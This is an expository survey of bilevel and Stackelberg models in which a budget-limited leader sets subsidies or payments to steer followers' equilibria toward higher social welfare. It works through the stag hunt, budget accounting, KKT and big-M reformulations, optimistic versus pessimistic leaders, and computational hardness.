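# Bilevel and Stackelberg Models of Designing Games for Social Welfare on a Limited Budget

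## The leader's problem and how its budget is counted

In bilevel and Stackelberg models of game design, a leader first sets some of the terms of a game, such as a subsidy, a toll or the capacity of a road. The followers see those terms and then play the game among themselves, each pursuing their own interests. The leader wants the followers to do well as a group but has a limited budget. Liu, Li and colleagues give several examples in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, including carbon taxes, surge pricing for ride-hailing, and the subsidies and penalties that governments tried against vaccine hesitancy.

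### Games, equilibria and two hunters

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium when each player's action is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing their action alone. Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs.

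The stag hunt is a small game that illustrates most of the leader's difficulties. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without consulting each other. If both choose stag, they catch it and each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing, while a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
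| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium with welfare 8, since a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, with welfare 6, since a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each hunter picks stag with probability 3/4, and the expected welfare is again 6. Telling the hunters that stag is better would not help, since they already know it. Stag is worth the risk only to a hunter who thinks the other will join in with a probability above 3/4. If both hunters think the probability is lower, both will hunt hare, and their doubts about each other will prove correct.

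### The general problem

Write θ for the design parameters, meaning the features of the game that the leader can change, and G(θ) for the game that results. Let x stand for the followers' actions, W(θ, x) for social welfare, K(θ, x) for what the scheme costs the leader, and B for the budget. The leader's problem is:

> choose θ to maximise W(θ, x)
> subject to: x is an equilibrium of G(θ), and K(θ, x) ≤ B.

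The leader controls only θ. The followers choose the actions x, which affect both welfare and cost, and the leader can influence x only by predicting how the equilibrium changes with θ. The problem is called "bilevel" because each follower solves their own optimisation problem, and those problems are constraints in the leader's. Specialists call this type of problem a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints, or MPEC. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) states it in nearly this form, for a leader who faces a range of games at once. When G(θ) has several equilibria, the optimistic version of the problem assumes that the followers play the one the leader likes best, and the pessimistic version assumes they play the one the leader likes least. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls these the strong and weak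 Stackelberg equilibrium.

The budget constraint matters more than its single line in the leader's problem suggests. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, point out that a party able to make big enough payments can bring about any outcome it likes. Alpcan, Pavel and Stefanovic (2010), in *An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design*, prove that in a class of games with smooth, strictly convex costs and a single equilibrium, a designer can move the equilibrium to any feasible point, including the welfare optimum. The designer does this by setting a linear price on each player's own action, equal to that player's marginal utility at the target point. The designer is assumed to know every utility function and to have no spending limit.

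### Where the model came from

The idea of a leader who anticipates a follower's response comes from the economics of duopoly. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled two firms that sell the same good and choose their quantities independently, with a price that falls as total output rises. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the model so that the larger firm knows how the smaller one will respond and plans accordingly. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, solves both versions in general form. As a numerical example, suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus total output. If its rival produces q, a firm maximizes its profit by producing (12 − q)/2. In Cournot's model both firms satisfy this formula, so each produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16. Stackelberg's leader instead substitutes the follower's formula into its own profit, which becomes q(12 − q)/2, and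 maximizes it by producing 6. The follower then produces 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

The two firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27. A welfare-minded leader uses the same foresight as Stackelberg's leader, but to raise social welfare rather than its own profit.

Optimisation theorists began studying this structure in the 1970s. *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, by Jerome Bracken and James McGill (1973), treats constraints that themselves contain optimisation problems, including certain games. Candler and Norton applied the structure to economic planning a few years later in *Multi-level programming and development policy*. They split a policy question into a "behavioral" problem, forecasting how the economy reacts, and a "policy" problem, choosing among the outcomes. They complained that existing models handled only one of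 the two, and they tested an algorithm that handled both together on a model of Mexican agriculture. Their approach is close to one of Salas's readings of the subject, in which there is only the leader's problem and the lower level is the leader's model of the followers. This reading seems right for policy, but it implies that the leader's optimum can be no better than that model.

In mechanism design, the better-known theory of setting rules for self-interested people, the designer does not know what the players want (how much a bidder values a painting, say) and looks for rules under which they reveal it truthfully. In the leader's problem, the payoffs are usually common knowledge. Alpcan and colleagues assume this, and concede that if players can give the designer false information, reaching a social optimum may not even be a realistic aim. The leader is constrained instead by limited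 power and money. The "interested party" of Monderer and Tennenholtz is an extreme case because it can only promise to pay, and cannot change the rules, forbid an action or levy a fine.

### Promised, worst-case and realised spending

Suppose the leader wants to be rid of the hare equilibrium. One way is to pay player 1 slightly more than 3 for hunting stag, whatever player 2 does. Stag then brings player 1 just over 7 in company and just over 3 alone, against 3 for hare. Stag has become strictly dominant, that is, better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Player 2 can work this out and hunts stag as well, because 4 is more than 3. Only the good equilibrium survives, and the leader has spent just over 3. (Exactly 3 would not do. Player 1 would then be indifferent when player 2 hunts hare, and the bad equilibrium would remain.)

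*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) describes a two-person project that succeeds only if both take part. If the players may hold any belief about each other, the leader has to make participation dominant for one of them, but subsidising the other as well would waste money.

The leader can instead make the subsidy conditional, promising player 1 the same sum, just over 3, only if player 1 hunts stag and player 2 does not. Player 1 then gets 4 from stag if player 2 also hunts stag and just over 3 otherwise, so stag is still strictly dominant. Player 2 reasons as before, both hunt stag, and the leader pays nothing. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, liken such promises to insurance. Here the promise covers only player 1's risk of hunting stag alone.

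In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, the promised payments are much larger than any payoff in the game. Two users each pick a fast or a slow machine. A user alone gets 6 from the fast machine or 4 from the slow one, and sharing a machine halves its value. The leader promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast machine, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. Fast is now dominant for user 1 and slow for user 2, so they pick different machines and the leader pays nothing. This method provably works for equilibria in general.

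"The scheme costs at most B" can therefore mean that B limits the sums the leader promises, the most the leader could end up paying, or what the leader actually pays once the followers reach equilibrium. A worst-case limit also depends on which outcomes are considered possible. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats, and take the largest total payment over the remaining outcomes. *Game Implementation* (2022) likewise defines cost as the worst-case amount of payments. Under that assumption, the promise to player 1 is not free. Neither of player 2's actions is dominated, so player 2 might still hunt hare, and the leader would then owe just over 3. To reduce the worst case to zero, the leader has to make the same promise to player 2, which makes stag dominant for both players.

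| Scheme in the stag hunt (each figure slightly above the number shown, except 0) | Total of all promises | Worst case if players only avoid dominated actions | Paid in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets a subsidy for stag in any event | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1 gets it only if alone with the stag | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each player gets it only if alone with the stag | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, promising more lowers the worst case. The two promises can never fall due together, because only one player at a time can be hunting stag alone, so a leader with just over 3 in reserve could honour either. A less cautious leader might use an average instead of the worst case. *Manipulation in Games*, by Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, defines a "uniform" cost that treats all undominated outcomes as equally likely. By that measure, the promise to player 1 alone costs just over 1.5.

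Which figure to cap depends on the leader's position. An agency that must set money aside for every commitment has to cap what it promises. A leader that may never overspend, however the players behave, has to cap the worst-case payment. Only a leader confident in the predicted equilibrium can budget on realised payments. Even then, the free scheme rests on two assumptions that Monderer and Tennenholtz state: the leader can observe what the players did, and the players believe the leader will pay. The second assumption fails if the leader promises a hunter 3 but is known to have only 1.

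The figure of 3 depends on what the players know. Heijmans also considers players who each get a slightly noisy private signal of the payoffs, which economists call a global game. The noise leaves a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses as if the other had an even chance of joining the project. With the stag hunt's numbers, stag is then worth 2 plus the subsidy and hare is worth 3, so a subsidy of about 1 to each hunter is enough. The total of about 2 is less than 3, but these subsidies are unconditional and the leader does pay them.

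Players who have not yet reached an equilibrium are a more serious problem for the budget. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies players who learn while repeating a game for T rounds. It assumes only that their average regret, the shortfall against the best single strategy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. For any fixed total budget, there is a T large enough that steering them to the chosen equilibrium is impossible. This is probably because learners experiment. In the stag hunt, some will hunt stag alone, and each time the leader must pay out on a promise that costs nothing in equilibrium. The total budget has to grow with T, but it can grow more slowly than T. In games where everyone moves once and at the same time, a constant cap on each round's payments is enough. The bound on the average payment then falls in proportion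 to T^(−1/4), so it halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

A leader with the power to tax can also make the payments cancel by requiring player 2 to pay player 1 just over 3 whenever player 1 hunts the stag alone. The bad equilibrium disappears as before, and the leader needs no money in any outcome. This condition, which economists call budget balance, is demanding in general. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that such economic constraints can limit the welfare a regulator can achieve. It identifies only a handful of studies that try to combine budget balance with maximal welfare and individual rationality, the requirement that each player be willing to accept the scheme.

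### Whether transfers count as welfare

The stag hunt's welfare figures of 8 and 6 exclude payments. This is reasonable if a payment only moves money from the leader to a hunter and a unit of money is worth the same to both. In one example, Thoma and colleagues instead sum the payoffs of the modified game, including subsidies. Counted this way, welfare under the unconditional subsidy is just over 11, and a leader with no limit on payments could raise welfare indefinitely by handing out money. *Manipulation in Games* subtracts the payments from the players' original payoffs. Welfare under the same subsidy is then a little under 5, which is worse than the 6 the hunters get from hunting hare without any intervention.

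So whether the leader should act can depend on the accounting convention. But the conditional promise gives 8 under every convention because no money is paid.

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Eidenbenz and colleagues call the net improvement "leverage". Their worst-case version compares the scheme with the best outcome that players who avoid dominated actions might have reached without it. In the stag hunt that outcome is already 8, so even the free promise has a leverage of zero. A leader who fears that the hunters would otherwise keep hunting hare would use 6 as the benchmark and find a gain of 2.

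### A cap on spending and a price on spending

For many problems, the leader can replace the cap with a charge λ on each unit of spending, maximising W − λK and adjusting λ until the spending fits the budget. The right λ is then the shadow price of the budget, the extra welfare that one more unit of money would buy.

Replacing the budget limit with a price λ on each unit of spending does not always give the right answer. Suppose project A costs 2 and adds 2 to welfare, project B costs 5 and adds 10, and the budget is 3. The leader cannot afford B, so the best choice is A alone. A is worth its cost only if λ is at most 1, and B only if λ is at most 2. Any price low enough to justify A therefore also justifies B, so no price leads the leader to choose A alone. Below 1 the leader would choose both projects and spend 7, between 1 and 2 it would choose B alone and spend 5, and above 2 it would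 choose nothing.

Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) shows that any solution found with a price is the best available for the same money. At λ = 1.5, for instance, the leader picks B, which is the best use of a budget of 5. But there may be no price at which the leader's choice uses the budget it actually has. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) recalls the standard conditions under which a suitable price exists: a convex set of options, a concave objective, convex costs and a mild technical qualification. Discrete choices do not meet these conditions.

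They also discuss randomising, where that has an acceptable meaning. If the leader funds B with probability 3/5, expected spending is exactly 3 and the expected gain is 6, three times the gain from A, and a price of 2 supports the choice. But the leader spends 5 whenever the draw favours B, which is allowed if the budget only has to hold on average but not if it is a hard cap.

In game design, the leader's effective choices tend to be discrete even when θ can vary continuously. In the stag hunt, an unconditional subsidy to one player removes the hare equilibrium only once it exceeds 3. A cap on realised spending adds a complication, because it restricts θ through the followers' reaction. Bilevel programming calls this a "coupling constraint". *On Coupling Constraints in Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The leader picks a number x,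 and the follower responds with the largest y available, which is the smaller of 2x and 6 − x. The leader must satisfy 5y ≤ 12.5 + x. Since y first rises with x and then falls, the constraint is violated in the middle of the range. The leader may choose x between about 0.43 and 1.39 or between about 2.92 and 5.57, but nothing in between, although every formula in the problem is linear.

Henke and colleagues also prove that, for linear problems in the optimistic version, the leader can replace the coupling constraint with a large enough finite penalty for violating it, without changing the optimal solutions. Unlike a price on spending, this penalty applies only to the excess. In the two-project example, a charge of more than 4 per unit of overspending makes A the best choice, because B alone exceeds the budget by 2 and nets less than 10 − 8 = 2, and both projects together net even less. The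 proof shows that a suitable penalty exists but gives no formula for it. How to compute one efficiently is an open question, and so is whether anything similar holds in the pessimistic version.

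## Equilibrium as a constraint, and the choice among several equilibria

A solver works with equations and inequalities, but an equilibrium among the followers is defined by several other optimisation problems, one for each follower. Modellers therefore usually write down the conditions that each follower's best choice must satisfy and add them all to the leader's problem as constraints.

### From best responses to equations

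In the stag hunt, let p be the probability that player 1 hunts stag and q the probability that player 2 does. Suppose the leader pays player 1 a subsidy s for hunting stag, whatever player 2 does. Player 1 then expects 4q + s from stag and 3 from hare, so player 1's expected payoff changes with p at the rate 4q + s − 3. Player 1's best choice is p = 1 if this rate is positive and p = 0 if it is negative, while any p is optimal if it is zero.

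The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions cover all three cases in one set of formulas. They attach a multiplier to each limit on p, here μ to the limit p ≥ 0 and ν to the limit p ≤ 1:

> 4q + s − 3 + μ − ν = 0
> μ ≥ 0, p ≥ 0, μp = 0
> ν ≥ 0, 1 − p ≥ 0, ν(1 − p) = 0

The products are the complementarity conditions, which require either the multiplier or the slack (the distance from the limit) in each pair to be zero. Player 2 has the same conditions with 4p − 3 as the rate. Without a subsidy, the combined system has exactly three solutions, which are the three equilibria. When both players hunt stag, ν is 1 for each. When both hunt hare, μ is 3 for each. In the mixed equilibrium, all the multipliers are zero.

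In the hare equilibrium, player 1's multiplier μ equals 3 − s, the amount by which the payoff from hare exceeds the payoff from stag. When s exceeds 3, μ would have to be negative, so the hare equilibrium no longer satisfies the system.

A variational inequality packs the same requirement into one line. Let F(x) list each player's marginal cost, which is the payoff rate with its sign reversed. A point x̄ solves the variational inequality if

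> F(x̄) · (x − x̄) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

In words, no feasible change of actions reduces costs to first order. In the stag hunt, F is (3 − s − 4q, 3 − 4p). At the hare equilibrium without a subsidy, this is (3, 3), and since p and q can only increase from there, the product cannot be negative. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, recall the standard result that the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria, provided each player's action set is closed and convex and their cost is smooth and convex in their own action.

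Software such as the modelling system GAMS can carry out the conversion. The user labels which variables belong to the leader and which to each follower, and GAMS writes out the KKT conditions and passes the converted problem to a solver. The followers may be single optimisers, variational inequalities or several players in a Nash equilibrium. But *Bilevel Programs*, a page of the GAMS manual, warns that even a global optimum of the converted problem may not be the true solution to the original.

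### When the rewriting is exact

First-order conditions only test whether a player's payoff is locally flat or rises towards a limit on the player's choice. Suppose two shops each choose a position between 0 and 1 on a street, and each shop's payoff is the square of the distance between them. The only equilibria put one shop at each end. If both shops stand at 1/2, each payoff has a slope of zero, so the point satisfies every KKT condition with all multipliers at zero. But this is the worst possible outcome for both shops, and either would gain by moving in either direction. A leader who wants the shops close together and relies on these conditions would wrongly conclude that the point is an equilibrium. The conditions fail here because each payoff curves upwards in the shop's own position, while the theory requires it to be straight or curve downwards.

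Convexity alone does not guarantee that the original and rewritten problems have matching global solutions. *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games* (Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta, 2025) proves that they do in the optimistic version if every follower's problem is convex and meets Slater's condition for every choice open to the leader. Slater's condition requires that the follower have some action that strictly satisfies all the inequality constraints.

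One of their examples shows what happens without it. The leader picks a number x and wants x close to 1 and both followers' choices close to zero. Each of the two followers picks a number yᵢ to minimise x(y₁ + y₂), subject to x·yᵢ² ≤ 0. For positive x the constraint forces yᵢ = 0, so the leader should choose x = 1, which achieves both its aims. But at x = 1 each follower's KKT equation becomes 1 + 0 = 0, which no multiplier can satisfy. The rewritten problem therefore excludes the correct solution and has x = 0 as its optimum. The stag hunt avoids both difficulties, since each expected payoff is linear in the player's own probability p and any p between 0 and 1 satisfies the bounds strictly.

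Even when the global solutions match, a local optimum of the rewritten problem need not be a local optimum of the original. To rule this out, Chaipunya and colleagues require the point to be locally optimal for every valid choice of multipliers, which they concede is hard to verify in practice. This limitation matters because many solvers for non-convex problems guarantee only a local optimum. Numerical tolerances are another limitation. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) describes a non-convex lower level in which a tiny permitted violation of the follower's constraints changes the leader's optimal decision and makes the optimistic and pessimistic answers differ.

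### Gaps in the feasible set and unbounded multipliers

The pairs (a, b) that satisfy a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0 form an L made up of the nonnegative halves of the two axes. The set is not convex, since (2, 0) and (0, 2) belong to it but their midpoint (1, 1) does not. *Complementarity by Construction* (2026) points out that adding ordinary linear constraints can cut the L into separate pieces.

The stag hunt's feasible set has two disconnected pieces. One is a straight line formed by the stag equilibrium, which exists at every subsidy s. The other consists of the hare equilibrium and the mixed equilibrium, which has p = 3/4 and q = (3 − s)/4. These two branches exist only for s ≤ 3 and join at s = 3. A solver that starts at the hare equilibrium and searches only nearby will therefore find no improvement and stop at a welfare of 6, although the same subsidy also permits 8.

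This depends on how the leader's problem is written. In the usual optimistic formulation, the leader chooses θ and x together, so the hare equilibrium is a local optimum. If the leader instead chooses θ alone and scores it by its best equilibrium, s = 0 already scores 8. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) notes that the two formulations have different local solutions and considers the second more reasonable for the leader.

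Complementarity also undermines the theory behind general-purpose solvers. These solvers identify an optimum by balancing the slope of the objective against the slopes of the binding constraints, each weighted by its multiplier. Constraint qualifications are conditions under which suitable multipliers exist and behave well. For example, under the constraints a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab ≤ 0, the first and third are binding at the point a = 0, b = 2. The slope of a is (1, 0) and the slope of ab is (2, 0). Because these slopes are parallel, they violate the linear independence qualification and leave the multipliers undetermined. The weaker Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification requires only a direction that leads strictly inside every binding inequality. No such direction exists here, because raising a also raises ab. Pozharskiy, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) explain in *CCOpt* that this qualification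 fails at every feasible point, so the set of multipliers is unbounded and standard methods become inefficient.

Specialised solvers temporarily relax the constraint ab ≤ 0. The oldest such method, from 2001, replaces it with ab ≤ τ and solves a series of problems as τ shrinks to zero. Other methods add ab to the objective as a penalty, or guess which member of each pair is zero and revise the guess.

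In the stag hunt, if hunting hare yields μ more than hunting stag and player 1 still hunts stag with probability p, then μp is the average payoff player 1 gives up. Relaxing the constraint to allow products up to τ therefore means accepting approximate equilibria, in which a hunter could gain a little by switching. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MESOB*, make such a compromise permanent. They model a service that recommends bids to advertisers in online auctions, and they replace the equilibrium constraint with a second objective, exploitability, which is the average gain available to an advertiser who departs from the recommendation. Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The service can then trade some stability for welfare, and in the limit the method can select among the Nash equilibria. This approach suits a planner whose advice people tend to follow better than a leader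 who only sets payments and so has less reason to expect followers to pass up gains.

### Big-M reformulations

When everything except the complementarity conditions is linear, the leader can turn each product into a yes-or-no choice. A variable z, equal to 0 or 1, and a large constant M replace μp = 0 with

> μ ≤ Mz and p ≤ M(1 − z).

If z is 0, μ must be 0, and if z is 1, p must be 0. Standard mixed-integer software can then search the combinations. The replacement is valid only if M is at least as large as the values that μ and p need to take. A limit for p is easy to find because a probability cannot exceed 1, but limits on multipliers are much harder to guess.

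*Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) gives a small example of what can go wrong. The leader picks x between 0 and 2 to make x + y as large as possible. The follower picks the smallest y ≥ 0 for which x − 0.01y ≤ 1. Up to x = 1 the follower can choose zero, but beyond that each unit of x raises y by 100. The leader's best choice is x = 2, which gives y = 100 and a total of 102. The follower's multiplier there is 100, because loosening the constraint by one unit would lower y by 100.

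If the modeller sets M to 50 for the multipliers, the software cannot reach this solution and returns x = 1 and y = 0, a total of 1. Modellers usually check whether any variable in the answer has hit its bound, and raise M if one has. Here the multipliers in the answer are 1 and 0, far below 50, so this check does not reveal the error. With M = 200, the software returns a total of 102. Pineda and Morales list many studies of electricity grids and markets that used this trial-and-error procedure.

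The same mistake in the stag hunt would hide the coordination problem. Player 2's multiplier at the hare equilibrium is 3 at every subsidy, so a bound of 2 on the multipliers would remove that equilibrium from the leader's model, even though the hunters could still play it.

For linear problems with a bounded feasible set, Salas proves that a large enough M exists. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows that such an M can be computed efficiently, although checking an arbitrary M is hard and the computed value may be much larger than necessary. The solver can instead branch on which member of each pair is zero, which requires no M.

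### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

Rewriting the equilibrium constraint does not settle which equilibrium the leader should expect. Each θ has a best-case and a worst-case welfare:

> W_best(θ) = the highest W(θ, x) over the equilibria x of G(θ)
> W_worst(θ) = the lowest W(θ, x) over the equilibria x of G(θ)

Within the budget, an optimistic leader maximises W_best and a pessimistic leader maximises W_worst. In the stag hunt, suppose the budget B caps the unconditional subsidy s to player 1 and welfare excludes payments.

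| Subsidy s | Welfare if both hunt stag | Welfare if both hunt hare | Welfare in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Above 3 | 8 | No longer an equilibrium | No longer an equilibrium |

The optimistic leader spends nothing, whatever the budget, and expects welfare of 8. The pessimistic leader also spends nothing if B is at most 3, but expects 6. Once B exceeds 3, the pessimistic leader pays player 1 slightly more than 3, and worst-case welfare jumps from 6 to 8.

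The last column is less intuitive, because a small subsidy on stag makes the mixed equilibrium worse. Player 1 mixes only when stag and hare are equally attractive, so if stag is subsidized, player 2 must hunt it with a lower probability. One can reasonably ignore this equilibrium, since a slight change in either hunter's beliefs would lead them away from it, and the pessimistic leader makes the same decision whether or not it is included.

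There is no smallest subsidy that guarantees 8. A subsidy of exactly 3 leaves the hare equilibrium in place, and any subsidy above 3 removes it, so a slightly smaller one would always work too. If the leader pays in whole cents, the smallest subsidy that works is 3.01. The problem also disappears with the conditional promise if the budget counts only realised payments, because every promise above 3 then costs the same.

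Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, find the same gap in a game where the leader mixes two actions, playing the second with probability ρ. Below ρ = 1/2, the two followers have a single equilibrium in pure actions, worth 5 + 5ρ to the leader. From 1/2 upwards, they have another one, worth only 1. The leader should therefore bring ρ as close to 1/2 as possible without reaching it, so the payoff approaches 7.5 but never equals it. Their algorithm computes this limit and, if no strategy attains it, finds a strategy whose payoff is within a chosen distance of it.

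The optimistic version is popular mainly because the leader can choose θ and x in one problem, and a solution exists under weaker assumptions. According to *Bilevel Programming Problems*, optimisation theorists prefer it for its simplicity, while the pessimistic version is more common in game theory. With a single follower, the optimistic assumption is often plausible too, because the follower is indifferent between the tied actions and a tiny extra payment can break the tie.

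This argument does not apply to games with several followers. In the hare equilibrium, each hunter would lose 3 by switching alone, so the hunters are not indifferent, and neither can choose the equilibrium. An optimistic leader would refuse to subsidise the hunters because it assumes they can coordinate without help, but the subsidy was meant to solve that coordination problem.

Optimistic plans can also be fragile. In another game from Coniglio and colleagues, with its free parameter set to 100, the optimistic leader plays ρ = 1/2 and expects 200. If ρ is even slightly off, the good equilibrium disappears and the leader gets about 50. The pessimistic plan, ρ = 1, guarantees 100. Raising the parameter can make the difference arbitrarily large.

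Pessimism gives the leader a guarantee, but it may mean paying to eliminate an equilibrium that nobody would have played. If the hunters were going to hunt stag anyway, the subsidy of just over 3 did not change what they did. The budget also becomes stricter. In the pessimistic problems of *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a constraint that involves the follower's action has to hold for every optimal response, and a cap on realised spending is such a constraint.

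The guarantee also assumes that followers optimise exactly. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) considers a leader who also guards against followers who settle for any payoff within δ of their best. If the hunters behave this way and play only pure strategies, with δ below 1, the subsidy must exceed 3 + δ.

The other objection to pessimism is that it makes the problem harder to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the pessimistic problem as effectively having three levels, because it adds a search for the worst of the followers' optimal responses. *Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria in normal-form and polymatrix games* (Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues, 2019) states that when followers may play mixed strategies, the pessimistic problem has no single-level formulation of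 polynomial size, and resorts to a heuristic.

*A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) disputes the view that the pessimistic problem is inherently harder than the optimistic one. It uses duality to turn the search for the worst response into a minimisation, which merges with the leader's own. The resulting problem has no complementarity conditions and can satisfy the linear independence qualification. If the follower's problem is linear and the leader's objective is a suitable quadratic, an ordinary quadratic solver can handle it. The method outperformed existing ones in preliminary experiments, although the usual second-order test for confirming a local optimum fails at every candidate point. The result assumes a single follower, so it would cover a game only if the equilibria are exactly the optima of one function.

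Coniglio and colleagues read the two values as the ends of the range within which the leader's result must fall, rather than treating either version as a prediction. That seems the most useful reading for a leader with no evidence on how the followers will behave, and the width of the range (6 to 8 in the stag hunt) measures how much the leader's result depends on their coordination. Stein and Zemkoho also mention partial-cooperation models, which optimise a weighted average of the two values. With equal weights, the stag hunt without a subsidy would have a value of 7, but the weights have to come from outside the model.

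### Unique equilibria, potentials and correlation

The question of selection disappears if the game has only one equilibrium for every θ the leader might choose. Parise and Ozdaglar list conditions on F that ensure this. The strongest, strong monotonicity, requires a constant α > 0 such that

> (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ α‖x − y‖² for all feasible x and y.

Strong monotonicity roughly requires each player's own action to affect their marginal cost more than the other players' actions do. Suppose two players choose nonnegative efforts x₁ and x₂, and player 1's cost is x₁²/2 + (Kx₂ − 3)x₁, with the same formula for player 2 after swapping x₁ and x₂. Strong monotonicity holds if K lies strictly between −1 and 1. At K = 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 2. At K = 2, there are three equilibria: both players choose 1, player 1 chooses 3 and player 2 chooses 0, or the reverse.

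The stag hunt violates the condition, because when both hunters become more willing to hunt stag, the marginal cost of stag falls for both. Thoma and colleagues observe that gradient-based methods for the leader's problem generally assume a unique Nash equilibrium, which excludes the coordination failures that a leader might most want to fix. Heijmans's version of the problem also has a single equilibrium, but this follows from assuming that players get their information from noisy private signals.

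In a potential game, one function has slopes that equal every player's marginal cost at once. For the stag hunt it is

> U(p, q) = (3 − s)p + 3q − 4pq.

Under the convexity assumptions above, the equilibria are the stationary points of U, meaning the solutions of its first-order conditions. If U is convex, replacing the equilibrium constraint with "the followers minimise U" keeps every equilibrium and leaves a simpler problem with a single artificial follower. Otherwise, it can exclude some equilibria. In the stag hunt, U is 0 when both hunt hare and 2 − s when both hunt stag. Without a subsidy, the minimiser is therefore the hare equilibrium, the worse of the two for welfare. It switches to stag once s exceeds 2, the same total as under Heijmans's noisy signals. A leader who assumed that the followers minimise U would budget for slightly more than 2, although hare remains an equilibrium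 up to and including 3. Minimising U is a third selection rule, between optimism and pessimism, and needs its own justification.

Thoma and colleagues change the equilibrium concept instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator or shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player who knows only their own recommendation wants to disobey. Let a be the probability that both hunters are told to hunt stag, and b the probability that only player 1 is. Without a subsidy, player 1 obeys a recommendation to hunt stag if 4a ≥ 3(a + b), or a ≥ 3b. All the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the set of correlated equilibria is convex. For example, the hunters can toss a public coin and hunt stag together on heads and hare together on tails, for an expected welfare of 7. Nash equilibria cannot be averaged this way, because if each hunter tosses a private coin, hare is the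 better choice for both.

Because the set of correlated equilibria is convex, a fixed rule can select a single one. Thoma and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions permit, and train neural networks to approximate it. In the stag hunt without a subsidy, this equilibrium gives an expected welfare of 6. Both players hunt stag with a probability of about 43%, both hunt hare with about 28%, and only one hunts stag with about 29%.

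At s = 3, the maximum-entropy equilibrium assigns probability one third to each of three outcomes: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or only player 1 hunts stag. This lowers expected welfare to about 5.7. Above 3, only joint stag hunting remains, and welfare jumps to 8. The leader cannot take a derivative across such a jump, so Thoma and colleagues let players forgo a small gain ε > 0, which makes the selected equilibrium differentiable with respect to θ almost everywhere. The leader's problem is still generally non-convex, because θ changes the conditions that define the equilibrium set.

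The reasons given for using correlated equilibria are fairly strong, because a designer can often send recommendations and players who learn from repeated play by certain no-regret methods converge to the set of these equilibria. The reasons given for the maximum-entropy rule are mostly computational. The leader cannot infer from this convergence which equilibrium the players will reach, and a leader who budgets on the maximum-entropy rule is relying on that 29% chance of a failed hunt without any evidence of how hunters behave.

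## Proofs that the general problem is hard

The stag hunt has only four outcomes, so one can find the best subsidy by hand. Larger games need an algorithm. For most of the general versions of the leader's problem, theorists have proved that no fast algorithm exists if certain widely believed conjectures hold.

### NP and the level above it

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. A typical question for the leader is whether some design within the budget raises welfare to at least 100. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer.

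NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take very long, but checking one only requires substituting it into the formula. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate SAT, or another problem already known to be NP-hard, into it. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so hardness results come with the condition "unless P = NP".

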